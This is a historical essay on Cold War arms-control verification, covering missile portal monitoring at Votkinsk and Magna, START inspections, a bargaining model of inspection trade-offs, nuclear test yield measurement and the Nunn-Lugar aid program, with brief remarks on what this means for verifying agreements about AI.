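American officials worried about a trick that Lajoie described as "a missile inside of a missile". Workers at Votkinsk could have kept assembling SS-20s, put them in sleeves that made them look like SS-25s and sent them out as legal missiles, giving Moscow a secret medium-range force. Lajoie doubted that anyone would try this at the one place in the Soviet Union where thirty Americans lived outside the gate. But the treaty had to satisfy senators as well as generals, so his agency planned for it.

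Missiles left Votkinsk by rail. Soviet officials had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 before it reached the gate, and state whether it contained a missile. Ground sensors set off an alarm in the American control room when a vehicle came out, and an infrared device measured its outline for comparison with an SS-20. The inspectors let smaller vehicles go. If the Soviets said a large one carried no missile, their escorts had to prove it, for instance by opening the containers. If it did carry a missile, the inspectors climbed into the railcar and measured the canister. Eight times a year they could choose a canister and have its front cap removed to look inside. Even then, they had trouble seeing the second stage, which was the one that mattered, because the third stage was in the way.

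The inspectors worked twelve-hour shifts and lived in a two-and-a-half-acre compound. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse from California who joined them in 1991, told Harahan's agency that they had to ask a day ahead to leave it, and that the hosts often said no. Most of the team worked for Hughes Technical Services, a private contractor, under a handful of military officers.

### CargoScan

Only eight canisters a year were opened, so the Americans designed an X-ray machine, CargoScan, to check them all. A cable pulled the railcar through a building, between a nine-million-electron-volt X-ray source and a detector, and the image showed the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. The machine did not exist when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. It cost between $6 million and $14 million, and it was late. Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican critic of arms agreements with Moscow, complained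 that it should have been at Votkinsk by December 1988, but engineers did not install the X-ray unit until January 1990.

Soviet officials had their own reasons for taking time. The treaty allowed imaging of only a slice of the missile, and a more powerful or wider beam could have revealed how the rocket motor worked and even what its fuel consisted of. The SS-25 was one of the Soviet Union's newest weapons. Moscow asked for extensive test results before approving the machine, and American officials privately called the requests reasonable.

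In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready. Soviet officials disagreed, objecting to how it stored images on magnetic tape, to the operating procedures and to the X-ray safety rules. On 1 March a railcar left the plant carrying a missile. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander, asked for a scan and the Soviets refused. The two sides agreed to park the car in the inspection building while their governments talked.

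It stood there for more than a week. American newspaper columnists reported that Soviet guards drew pistols on unarmed technicians. Lifflander (2015), one of the inspectors, writes in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the guards carried rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and at one stage put them down to throw a foam football with the Americans. The plant faced fines from the Soviet defense ministry for late delivery, which had reached $27,000, and its managers asked half-jokingly whether the Americans would help pay.

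On the evening of 9 March the managers announced that the car was leaving. Peterson told them they were denying the United States its rights under the treaty and asked them to open the canister. They did, and the inspectors saw by flashlight that the missile had three stages, which identified it as an SS-25. The car left, and two more followed the same day without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), the administration feared that conservative critics would use the episode against the next treaties. A week earlier it had emerged that East Germany was secretly holding 24 SS-23 missiles, which Moscow said it had handed over before the treaty took effect.

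Both governments then sent experts to Votkinsk. In five days they agreed on changes to the equipment and procedures that met the Soviet objections while still letting the machine do what the treaty allowed, and by the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles. Lifflander reports that Washington classed the affair as an "ambiguity", not a violation.

Reciprocity does not seem to have helped much in the dispute over the American X-ray machine. The Soviet Union had the same right to install one at its portal in Utah but chose not to, so it had no scanner of its own to lose if it blocked the American one. The two sides disagreed about how much the machine would reveal, and engineers resolved this by adjusting the machine and its procedures.

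### A missile plant for a motor plant

The United States opened Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, to Soviet monitoring. The plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until June 1987. The United States no longer assembled any missile that looked like a banned one, so the treaty let the Soviet Union monitor an agreed former production plant instead. Harahan writes that Washington designated Magna "for reasons of reciprocity".

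State and city officials welcomed the Soviet inspectors when they arrived in July 1988. Workers had built a two-mile double fence to separate the plant from the rest of the Hercules complex, which made motors for the MX and Trident missiles. Between 400 and 500 vehicles left the plant each week, and the Soviets stopped any that could hold the first stage of a Pershing II. They used four television cameras, compared with the Americans' 28 at Votkinsk, and measured trucks with a striped pole.

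The exchange was formally equal, but the Americans learned much more from it. Soviet inspectors could confirm that an American company had stopped making a motor. American inspectors saw every new SS-25 that came off the line and recorded the number in a monthly report, although the treaty put no limit on SS-25s. Lajoie admitted that his people were "poking around a Soviet ICBM" to verify a treaty about shorter-range missiles. Under another provision, the Soviets opened the roofs of their SS-25 garages six times in the first year and wheeled the missiles out for twelve hours so that American satellites could photograph them. The United States had no comparable mobile missile, so the rule applied only to Soviet bases.

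Harahan's account of the negotiations suggests why Moscow accepted portal monitoring. The Soviets had announced that they would keep producing the SS-25, a missile similar to the SS-20, and their own negotiators proposed letting Americans at Votkinsk use sensors and imaging devices. Moscow therefore seems to have agreed to monitoring in order to keep the SS-25. If, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union went twelve months without assembling such missiles, both sides would lose their right to portal monitoring. Formal reciprocity made the arrangement easier to accept, since no Soviet official had to defend having inspectors only at his own country's factory gate, but Moscow probably had little interest in what the Magna plant produced.

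American officials had begun to feel the burden of reciprocal inspections too. In 1989 one official predicted that negotiators of the next treaty would give more attention to what he called the "Red-on-Blue dimension", meaning Soviet inspectors at American plants and the expense of hiding secrets from them.

### START and the counting of warheads

START, which the two countries signed in July 1991, is better evidence for the claim about equal forces. In the data they exchanged for September 1990, each had a little over 10,000 long-range warheads by the treaty's counting rules. Each agreed to cut to 6,000 warheads on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. The cuts were therefore about the same size, although only the Soviet Union had to halve its force of heavy SS-18 missiles.

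A ceiling above zero made inspection harder. The treaty provided for twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition, besides continuous monitoring. Some, such as baseline and closeout inspections, followed INF models. The State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, an annex to the treaty's rules, also lists inspections of new facilities, suspect sites, and mobile missiles after they had dispersed from their bases.

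The most delicate task was counting the warheads on a missile ready for use. Each type of missile had an agreed number, and inspectors had to be able to tell that a particular missile carried no more. They chose a missile at a base, and the hosts could not remove any warheads until the inspectors had seen it. Technicians then opened the nose of the missile, sometimes out of the inspectors' sight, and could cover the warheads so that only their number showed. The inspectors had up to fifteen minutes to look from a spot within five meters. Afterwards they could search the vehicle or workshop for removed warheads. The same rules applied to American and Soviet missiles.

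START also covered flight tests. A missile under test radios back measurements of its speed, fuel and staging, known as telemetry. The other side listens in because these measurements help it work out how much the missile can carry and how many warheads it releases. The two countries agreed, with a few exceptions, not to encrypt telemetry, and to hand over tapes of each test along with the information needed to read them. This exchange was close to equal in substance, since both sides were testing long-range missiles.

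Portal monitoring continued under START on less intrusive terms. The State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* required Russian escorts to declare a missile at least thirty minutes before it reached the gate. Monitors could view and measure each canister and read its serial marking, but they could no longer X-ray missiles.

The later history of the portals is the hardest test of how much reciprocity mattered. *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had taken over the inspections, gives the dates. American monitoring under START began in January 1995 at Votkinsk and at Pavlograd in Ukraine, and Pavlograd closed that May. Russia had the right to monitor a Thiokol plant at Promontory, Utah, that assembled the MX (Peacekeeper) missile. That right lapsed in April 2001, a year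 after the United States gave notice that it had stopped producing the missile. A month later, monitoring under the INF Treaty ended at both Votkinsk and Magna. Russia then had no monitors at any American plant, but Americans stayed at Votkinsk because Russia was still building mobile missiles there.

For more than eight years, until START expired in December 2009, the United States had portal monitors in Russia while Russia had none in Utah. The same rule applied to both countries, and Russia would have had monitors in Utah if the United States had kept building the Peacekeeper missile. Russia complied to the end, but its officials complained that the arrangement was one-sided, and New START, the treaty that followed, had no portal monitoring. Apparently, a government will comply with an unequal exchange it has already signed but will not agree to it again.

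### Parity without inspection

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and the SALT agreements treated the two as rough equals. Yet Moscow refused foreign inspectors at its missile sites for another fifteen years. Equal forces were therefore not enough to produce inspections, and something else had to change in the 1980s, whether the leader, the fear of war or the state of the economy. Parity better explains why agreement was possible than why it happened.

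China's position supports the view that a country with inferior forces will not agree. In July 2020 the American government was pressing China to join its nuclear talks with Russia. Fu Cong, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, said China would be happy to join the next day if the United States came down to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. In August 2025 a ministry spokesman called such talks neither reasonable nor realistic. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had just over 600 warheads, while the United States had disclosed a stockpile of about 3,700.

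The argument is more than a pretext. An equal ceiling near the American level would let China build several times what it has, which Washington does not want, and a lower ceiling for China alone would write its inferiority into a treaty. Inspection would also hurt China, because a state with a small arsenal depends on its rival not knowing exactly where every missile is. This seems to have been Khrushchev's position in 1962, when his few rocket bases were easy to list. A government behind in AI could make a similar argument.

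China's own record, though, suggests that equal rights can matter more than equal forces. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States and Russia declared the world's largest stocks of chemical weapons and China declared none. The convention set the same limit of zero for all three and subjected them to the same inspections. The INF Treaty also set a limit of zero, which required very unequal cuts. In both cases, the weaker party did not have to accept a permanently smaller number, and the stronger party did not have to let its rival build up to a common limit. Zero is not on offer for nuclear weapons as a whole, so the argument about numbers remains persuasive there.

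China's objections to arms control also go beyond numbers. In November 2023 Chinese and American officials held a rare meeting on arms control that did not require either side to limit anything. In July 2024 Beijing suspended the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The American stockpile was several times the size of China's on both dates, so the gap alone cannot explain why Beijing agreed to talk and then stopped. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would weaken the objection about numbers. But the Soviet Union kept inspectors away from its missiles for another fifteen years after it caught up with the United States.

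## The view that acceptance depends on what inspectors can learn

Throughout the years of refusal, officials in both capitals worried about what inspectors would learn beyond what they had come to check. On the information view, this worry determines which agreements are possible. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) states this view most precisely.

The worry that inspection would expose secrets is about as old as the nuclear rivalry. In 1951 the CIA studied what would happen if the two countries counted and inspected each other's forces. Its analysts wrote that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room to hide things but would disclose more American secrets. They judged field by field which side would gain more, and expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" in atomic research. Coe and Vaynman quote the study in their online appendix, along with a 1959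 Soviet disarmament proposal that described the same tradeoff from the Soviet side. That same year Moscow signed the Antarctic Treaty, which lets member states inspect each other's stations, but it had few military secrets to lose there.

### A bargain between two states

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals fail to agree not to arm, when arming is expensive and they could share the savings. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. They reply that a state can show it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect, but that the other side will then see more than it needs to check compliance.

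In their model, two states, A and B, dispute something of value. In each round, A proposes a division, and B accepts or rejects it. B also decides whether to admit A's monitors and whether to try to arm. An attempt costs B k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, A finds out at once and has to offer B more from then on. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when monitors are inside. Instead of making an offer, A can attack B or start an arms race, and either would be costly for both.

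A deal has to meet two conditions. The first, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, is that B must expect to lose by cheating. Without inspectors, it reads:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − N) − k

S is what the two states together save through the deal, W is what B would have once armed, N is what B gets with no deal, and δ, a number below 1, discounts future rounds. The right side is B's expected gain from a secret attempt. The left side is what B stands to lose, because A withdraws its reward whether the attempt succeeds or A catches it. With inspectors inside, τ rises, and the terms for punishment change a little because A can use what it has learned.

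The second condition is the security requirement. Inspectors may find targets or weak points that would help A in a war or an arms race. If G is what A would get from such a conflict after its inspectors had been inside, then:

1 + δG − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)N] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right side is the total value in dispute over all rounds. The inequality fails when A's gain from exploiting its access plus B's gain from expelling the inspectors and arming openly exceeds that total.

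Invented numbers, not Coe and Vaynman's, show how the conditions work. If δ is 0.9, the total value is 10. Without a deal, an arms race leaves A with 5.5 and B with 4, and wastes 0.5. B would have 8 if it armed successfully. Each attempt reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and has a one in ten chance of success, so a secret attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × (8 − 4) − 0.1, or 0.26, to B. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 0.5, where τ is the chance that A's satellites would catch an unfinished program. If τ is at least about 0.53, the expected loss is at least 0.26, and the two states can make a deal without inspectors.

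Suppose satellites alone would catch B cheating 30 percent of the time, and inspectors would raise that to 70 percent. B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 3.86 to B. A deal that gives B at least that much can give A at most about 5.71. If what the inspectors learn raises A's prospects in an arms race from 5.5 to 5.6, the deal still works. If it raises them to 6, A does better by using that knowledge in an arms race than by keeping the deal, so B will not let the inspectors in. B might offer to admit them to fewer buildings, but if that cuts detection to 40 percent, B again does better by cheating.

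When inspectors learn nothing of military use, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, and it never requires perfect detection. When both states can arm and both must admit monitors, a severe trade-off for either one rules out an agreement. How severe the trade-off is depends on the weapon and on what else is kept nearby. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are large, slow and few. Turning the material into a bomb is a small job that a state can pass off as ordinary explosives testing at a military base, so checking for it would mean visiting many bases.

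The model treats each state as a single decision maker, with no disputes between ministries, and assumes that A's monitors never raise a false alarm. In practice, both disputes and false alarms mattered. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to keep, because a state that complied might still be punished.

### How well the history fits

Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case of a government that refused full inspection even though it had no banned weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were big enough to conceal a laboratory. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while helping his opponents. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would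 endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

Britain had a similar reason to refuse inspection in the early 1930s. The great powers had limited battleships by treaty without inspectors, because spies and newspapers would almost certainly notice a ship that took years to build. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and the First Lord spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Khrushchev seems to have had the same fear about his missiles thirty years later.

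In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers at existing numbers, with extensive inspections, and Moscow refused. American officials privately decided that inspections of plants making missile nose cones would not be in their interest either. The 1972 SALT agreement limited launchers, which satellites could now count, and needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, but the Soviet Union had another reason to refuse the freeze: it would have locked in Soviet inferiority in numbers. Soviet military missiles had also become easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s the two used the same boosters and launch sites, and American analysts struggled to separate the programs. By 1971 the military missiles stood in silos and the space rockets on large pads at well-known sites.

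The INF Treaty is a harder case for the theory. Coe and Vaynman argue that the talks of 1980 to 1983 failed because "anytime, anywhere" inspections would have exposed too much, and that the treaty became possible once negotiators devised safer ones. Their argument explains the American side well, including the shorter list of inspections that Washington proposed in August 1987. American officials worried that inspections would expose stealth aircraft and radars. They nicknamed the original proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory, and the CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection altogether. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his memoir that greater certainty about Soviet behavior meant more risk to American secrets unrelated to the treaty.

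The theory fits the Soviet side less well. The early talks collapsed over the arrival of American missiles in Europe, not over inspection. In August 1986 the Politburo debated inspections of conventional forces. The diplomat Oleg Grinevsky argued that the Soviet Union would learn useful things about American forces. Marshal Akhromeyev objected that foreigners would find the Soviet divisions in Europe weak and disorganized and "see all that shame". The political members overruled him. Foreign Minister Shevardnadze later wrote that the opposition to inspections had mostly been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

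Coe and Vaynman treat this as a reassessment in which Soviet leaders concluded that inspections threatened the generals' reputations more than the country's defenses. That may be right, but the sites held much the same secrets in 1986 as in 1983, while the people judging them had changed. Because Coe and Vaynman measure the severity of the trade-off largely by what leaders thought of it, their theory can fit almost any change of mind. It is more useful where the secrets themselves can be compared, as with launchers and nose-cone plants.

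### Missiles and microbes

Political scientists have since studied this trade-off by sorting two dozen military technologies according to two properties. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which affects how closely inspectors must look. The other is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology, which affects how much else inspectors would see.

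| Military and civil uses | Breadth of use | Examples | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Limits, checked by satellite and later by inspectors |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships, combat aircraft | Limits, with no inspection or with inspectors confined to certain places and times |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium | Limits with intrusive inspection |
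| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Biotechnology since the 1950s, satellites since the 1970s, cyber weapons | Almost no agreements that can be checked |

A laboratory that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and its equipment reveals little about which it is doing. After the molecular biology discoveries of the early 1950s, the same methods spread through medicine, farming and industry. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons but has no inspections. In 1991, after the discovery of a huge secret Soviet program, the United States opposed adding inspections. It did so mainly to protect its own defensive research, according to a history of the Soviet program that Coe and Vaynman cite. The same scheme puts AI in this hardest group.

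Anti-satellite arms control followed a similar course. In the 1960s American analysts were confident they could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and Washington had no good way to prove the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban could not be verified and that inspecting spacecraft would disclose too much. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

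The scheme also has exceptions. Chemical plants are common, and some can make both pesticides and nerve agents, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has some of the most intrusive inspections of any treaty. Armies had few uses for chemical weapons, so inspectors threatened company secrets more than military ones. Intrusive inspections of nuclear plants fell mostly on countries without nuclear weapons. Technology alone therefore does not determine whether governments accept inspections. They have to find out in practice how much a given inspection would reveal, as several tried to do before committing themselves.

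### Measuring a nuclear test

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to single nuclear explosions for civil purposes such as excavation. The US Senate did not consent to either treaty for years, but both governments said they were observing the limits.

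The main account of what followed is van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993). Gregory van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists and Christopher Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental group that had put seismometers in Kazakhstan. Both favored further limits on testing and had reason to defend seismology, but readers can follow their technical argument step by step.

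Seismometers anywhere in the world can detect a 150-kiloton test, so the dispute was about how large the tests were. Seismologists average many stations' readings of the first waves to arrive, then convert the result into a yield with a formula based on past explosions of known size. The American formula was based mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. Rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits them better, so a bomb of the same size looks bigger there. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also carries waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

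Analysts therefore had to apply a correction to Soviet tests. In 1977 the scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring service agreed that a correction was needed, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. With that smaller correction, some tests seemed to break the limit, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government accused Moscow of "likely" violations. Critics of Soviet conduct estimated yields of 260 to 800 kilotons. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes calculated that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons, as the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute reported in *nuclear test detection*. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out false alarms of this kind.

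The officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. The standard method was accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that for a 150-kiloton test, 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine answered that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of producing a reading of 150 or below, so a government planning to cheat could not count on such a low reading. Combining several kinds of seismic wave would also reduce the error. With three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, the combined factor is about 1.5.

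### CORRTEX and the Joint Verification Experiment

President Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface measure how fast the cable shortens, and analysts use this to work out how fast the shock wave spreads and calculate the yield.

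The cable had to be close to the bomb to work, which created a secrecy problem. A cable a few meters away could pick up the electromagnetic pulse that a nuclear explosion gives off in its first instants, and a weapon designer might learn something about how the device worked from the pulse's timing. The foreign team also needed to know where the bomb lay in its canister and what surrounded it. A seismometer thousands of kilometers away reveals none of this. Test officials could limit what the foreign team learned by filtering the cable's signals and agreeing in advance on what the visitors could see, but they needed to find out whether the reading would still be good.

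In August 1986 the administration predicted, from four experiments in Nevada, that CORRTEX yield estimates would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. That figure applied only to tests above 50 kilotons in kinds of rock where Americans had tested before. An error of one meter in the distance between bomb and cable would shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, the data gave anything from 45 to 175 kilotons until analysts used their experience to choose a narrower stretch of the recording. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. A background estimate from the same debate put seismic methods at the same factor of 1.3 once the Soviet site was calibrated.

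American and Soviet weapons scientists met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to try both methods on real explosions. Secretary of State George Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the agreement for the Joint Verification Experiment in Moscow on 30 May 1988. Each side would explode one device at its own site while teams from both countries measured it with their own equipment, according to *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. An American C-5 transport landed near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk.

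The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with several dozen Soviet scientists present. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX gave a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had put it at 140, the planned yield. If 140 was right, the CORRTEX estimate was 11 to 16 percent too high. That is well within the claimed factor of 1.3, but it was awkward for Washington, which had promoted CORRTEX as the solution to seismology's errors. A single test cannot show which method is generally better.

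The Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989) combined two kinds of seismic wave and estimated the yield at 113 kilotons. The US government refused to release its on-site yield data to outside scientists, although Moscow had given permission, and a lawsuit to obtain them failed.

The experiment still gave seismologists something they had wanted since the 1970s, a yield measured on site that could calibrate distant stations. The Soviet Union also supplied the yields of five past tests. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol to the treaty. For tests planned above 50 kilotons, it allowed the other side to use the cable or to record the explosion at designated seismic stations in the testing country. For tests planned above 35 kilotons, inspectors could take rock samples at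 the site. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the United States never used the cable at a Soviet test under the treaty, although it had renegotiated the treaty for that purpose.

### Seismologists, a cruiser and mock inspections

Years earlier, the two governments had nearly run a less intrusive trial, using seismic stations inside the Soviet Union. In 1979 American negotiators proposed a station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviets accepted a few months later. By then the United States had tightened its export controls in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Those controls stopped the project because they prevented the United States from supplying the equipment.

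The NRDC's project with the Soviet Academy of Sciences began during a Soviet halt to nuclear testing. Its instruments recorded earthquakes and distant explosions, and showed how well waves traveled through the rock around the test site, which Americans needed to know to correct their estimates of Soviet test yields. The Soviet hosts could accept this partly because they were not testing at the time. When testing resumed in February 1987, they had the Americans switch the instruments off during nuclear tests. So the project did not show that the Soviet military would let foreigners measure a nuclear test.

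The same American group and the Academy later took up the harder problem of telling whether a missile carries a nuclear warhead. Long-range cruise missiles on ships can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads and look the same from outside. In July 1989 American scientists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and placed a radiation detector on a launch tube that held a nuclear-armed missile. The detector picked up gamma rays from both uranium and plutonium. Soviet scientists flew a neutron detector past in a helicopter and detected the warhead from a distance.

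A good gamma-ray detector gives the inspector clues to a warhead's design, because the spectrum depends on what the weapon contains and how much material lies around it. An information barrier is meant to hide those clues. The detector sits in a sealed box with a computer that compares the reading with an agreed standard, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. American and Russian laboratories worked on such devices in the 1990s. But each side must trust the box. The owner of the warhead fears that it may store or leak the full reading, and the inspector fears that someone has rigged it to show green.

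CargoScan, the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, was a partial step in this direction because it imaged only a slice of each missile. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had tested portal monitoring at a full-scale mock-up in the United States before the treaty. Even so, the Soviets later complained that the machine took images several centimeters larger than the treaty allowed. Coe and Vaynman count the sensor among the reasons the Soviets came to see inspection as safe, though the Soviets can only have had a promise of it when they signed.

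For chemical weapons, governments rehearsed the inspections themselves. In 1984 the US Defense Department favored a treaty under which inspectors could enter any military or government-owned site. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that Soviet inspectors could then demand access to secret American facilities unrelated to chemical weapons, and that Washington should not propose what it could not accept. In the late 1980s governments on both sides of the Cold War began holding practice inspections at their own chemical plants. Britain also sent mock inspectors into its own military sites at short notice to see what a real team would find out. The Soviet Union showed foreign diplomats its chemical munitions at Shikhany in October 1987, and from 1989 Americans and Soviets visited each other's sites.

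The practice inspections did more to produce rules than to provide reassurance. Officials learned which rooms they could open, what they could cover with a sheet and how to show an inspector that a locked cabinet held no nerve agent. Those methods became the treaty's provisions on managed access. By 1991 the United States had retreated from its demand for access anywhere at any time.

### Whether the trials created agreement

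The James Martin Center credits the Joint Verification Experiment with making ratification of the test treaty possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was personal contact with American physicists. In the Center's *Joint Verification Experiment*, the Russian weapons scientist Evgeny Avrorin calls trust the most important result and describes an American colleague who could no longer imagine the two countries starting a war. These recollections are sincere, and the participants went on to work together for twenty years, but they did not decide whether there would be a treaty.

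The order of events suggests that the political decision came first. Shultz and Shevardnadze issued their joint statement on the test talks on 9 December 1987, the day after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. By then Moscow had accepted resident inspectors at a missile plant. A Soviet foreign ministry official told van der Vink and Paine's side of the debate that, after the unilateral halt to testing failed to persuade Washington, Soviet negotiators wanted above all "not to offend" the Reagan and Bush administrations, because they hoped for cuts in long-range missiles and conventional forces. Both countries had also been observing the 150-kiloton limit since 1976, so the experiment settled how to check an existing restriction.

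The American motives were mixed too. The CORRTEX cable can't detect a secret test, because someone has to drill a hole for it beforehand. A Pentagon official responsible for nuclear arms control wrote, soon after leaving the Reagan administration, that colleagues who opposed a complete test ban saw this as an advantage, because the more time the two sides spent on CORRTEX, the less pressure there would be for a ban. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the dispute was really about whether to stop testing, and that doubts about verification were a pretext. Coe and Vaynman attribute such domestic disputes mainly to the trade-off between transparency and security, since hawks would have nothing to object to if safe inspections could satisfy them. In this case, however, better seismic monitoring was available and would have revealed few secrets, but the opponents of a ban did not want it.

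Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, suggests asking why rivals negotiate before asking how they could verify an agreement. The Black Sea experiment supports this suggestion. It showed that an inspector could detect a warhead on a ship, but the US Navy did not want inspectors on its ships, and in 1991 the two governments left sea-launched cruise missiles out of START's inspections and made separate declarations about them. The rehearsals of chemical inspections had more effect because the governments that held them already wanted a convention and did not know what kind of inspection they could accept.

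The Nevada test shows how little the measurement mattered once both governments wanted an agreement. The American explosion exceeded the treaty's limit when measured by the method the United States had demanded. The State Department still announced that it conformed to the treaty, and the chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said that neither side had a problem with the test. Five years earlier, the United States had accused Moscow of cheating on the basis of similar readings from Kazakhstan.

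## The view that weakness and money bought access

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union were each in a position to refuse the other's technicians. By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia had most of the Soviet weapons but too little money to guard, move or dismantle them. The United States offered to pay, and for the next two decades American officials and contractors worked at Russian missile bases, naval sites and chemical depots. The program, which gave Russia no right to visit American sites in return, is the main case for the bargaining-power view.

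Most people called the Cooperative Threat Reduction program Nunn-Lugar, after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who sponsored the 1991 law that created it. The Pentagon ran it, and the Energy and State Departments ran related programs. Congress gave it about $300 million to $400 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*.

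### The terms of the aid

The two governments signed the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992) in Washington on 17 June 1992. This umbrella agreement covers the "safe, secure dismantlement" of Russian weapons. Its audit provision, Article XIII, let American officials examine, on request, how Russia was using any equipment, training or service the United States had supplied, "if possible at sites of their location or use". They could also inspect the related records until three years after the agreement ended. The right covered only what American money had paid for, and Russian ministries could easily refuse requests because the two sides had left the procedures to be worked out later.

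The other obligations fell almost entirely on Russia. It gave up claims against the United States for damage to its property or injury to its personnel, and took responsibility for claims by third parties. It exempted the work from tax and let American equipment through customs without inspection. American officials received the legal immunities of an embassy's technical staff. The INF Treaty, signed less than five years earlier, had given both sides' inspectors the same rights, but here only the United States had auditors. This difference is the best evidence for the bargaining-power view, since it is hard to imagine Moscow signing such a document in 1987.

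### What the money paid for

In their foreword to the program's official history, *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), Nunn and Lugar list what the program had achieved across the former Soviet Union.

| Weapons | Number |
|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear warheads deactivated | more than 7,600 |
| Nuclear-capable missiles destroyed | more than 2,500 |
| Missile launchers destroyed | 1,187 |
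| Bombers destroyed | 155 |
| Submarines destroyed | 33 |
| Chemical munitions destroyed | about 1.7 million |

The totals include weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which gave up the nuclear arms they had inherited. The warhead figure should also be read with care, because Americans did not watch Russian workers take the warheads apart.

Between 1992 and 2003 Congress authorized $6.4 billion for this and related programs, of which $2.65 billion went to destroying and dismantling weapons, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office. By 2012 the Russian Foreign Ministry put the amount spent in Russia at about $5 billion, The Moscow Times reported.

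Russia did need the money. Harahan writes that Russian requests for help increased after the ruble collapsed in 1998. The Defense Ministry could not pay the railways to carry its warheads to storage and dismantlement sites, so from January 2002 the Pentagon paid for 153 shipments, which it estimated moved two to three thousand warheads.

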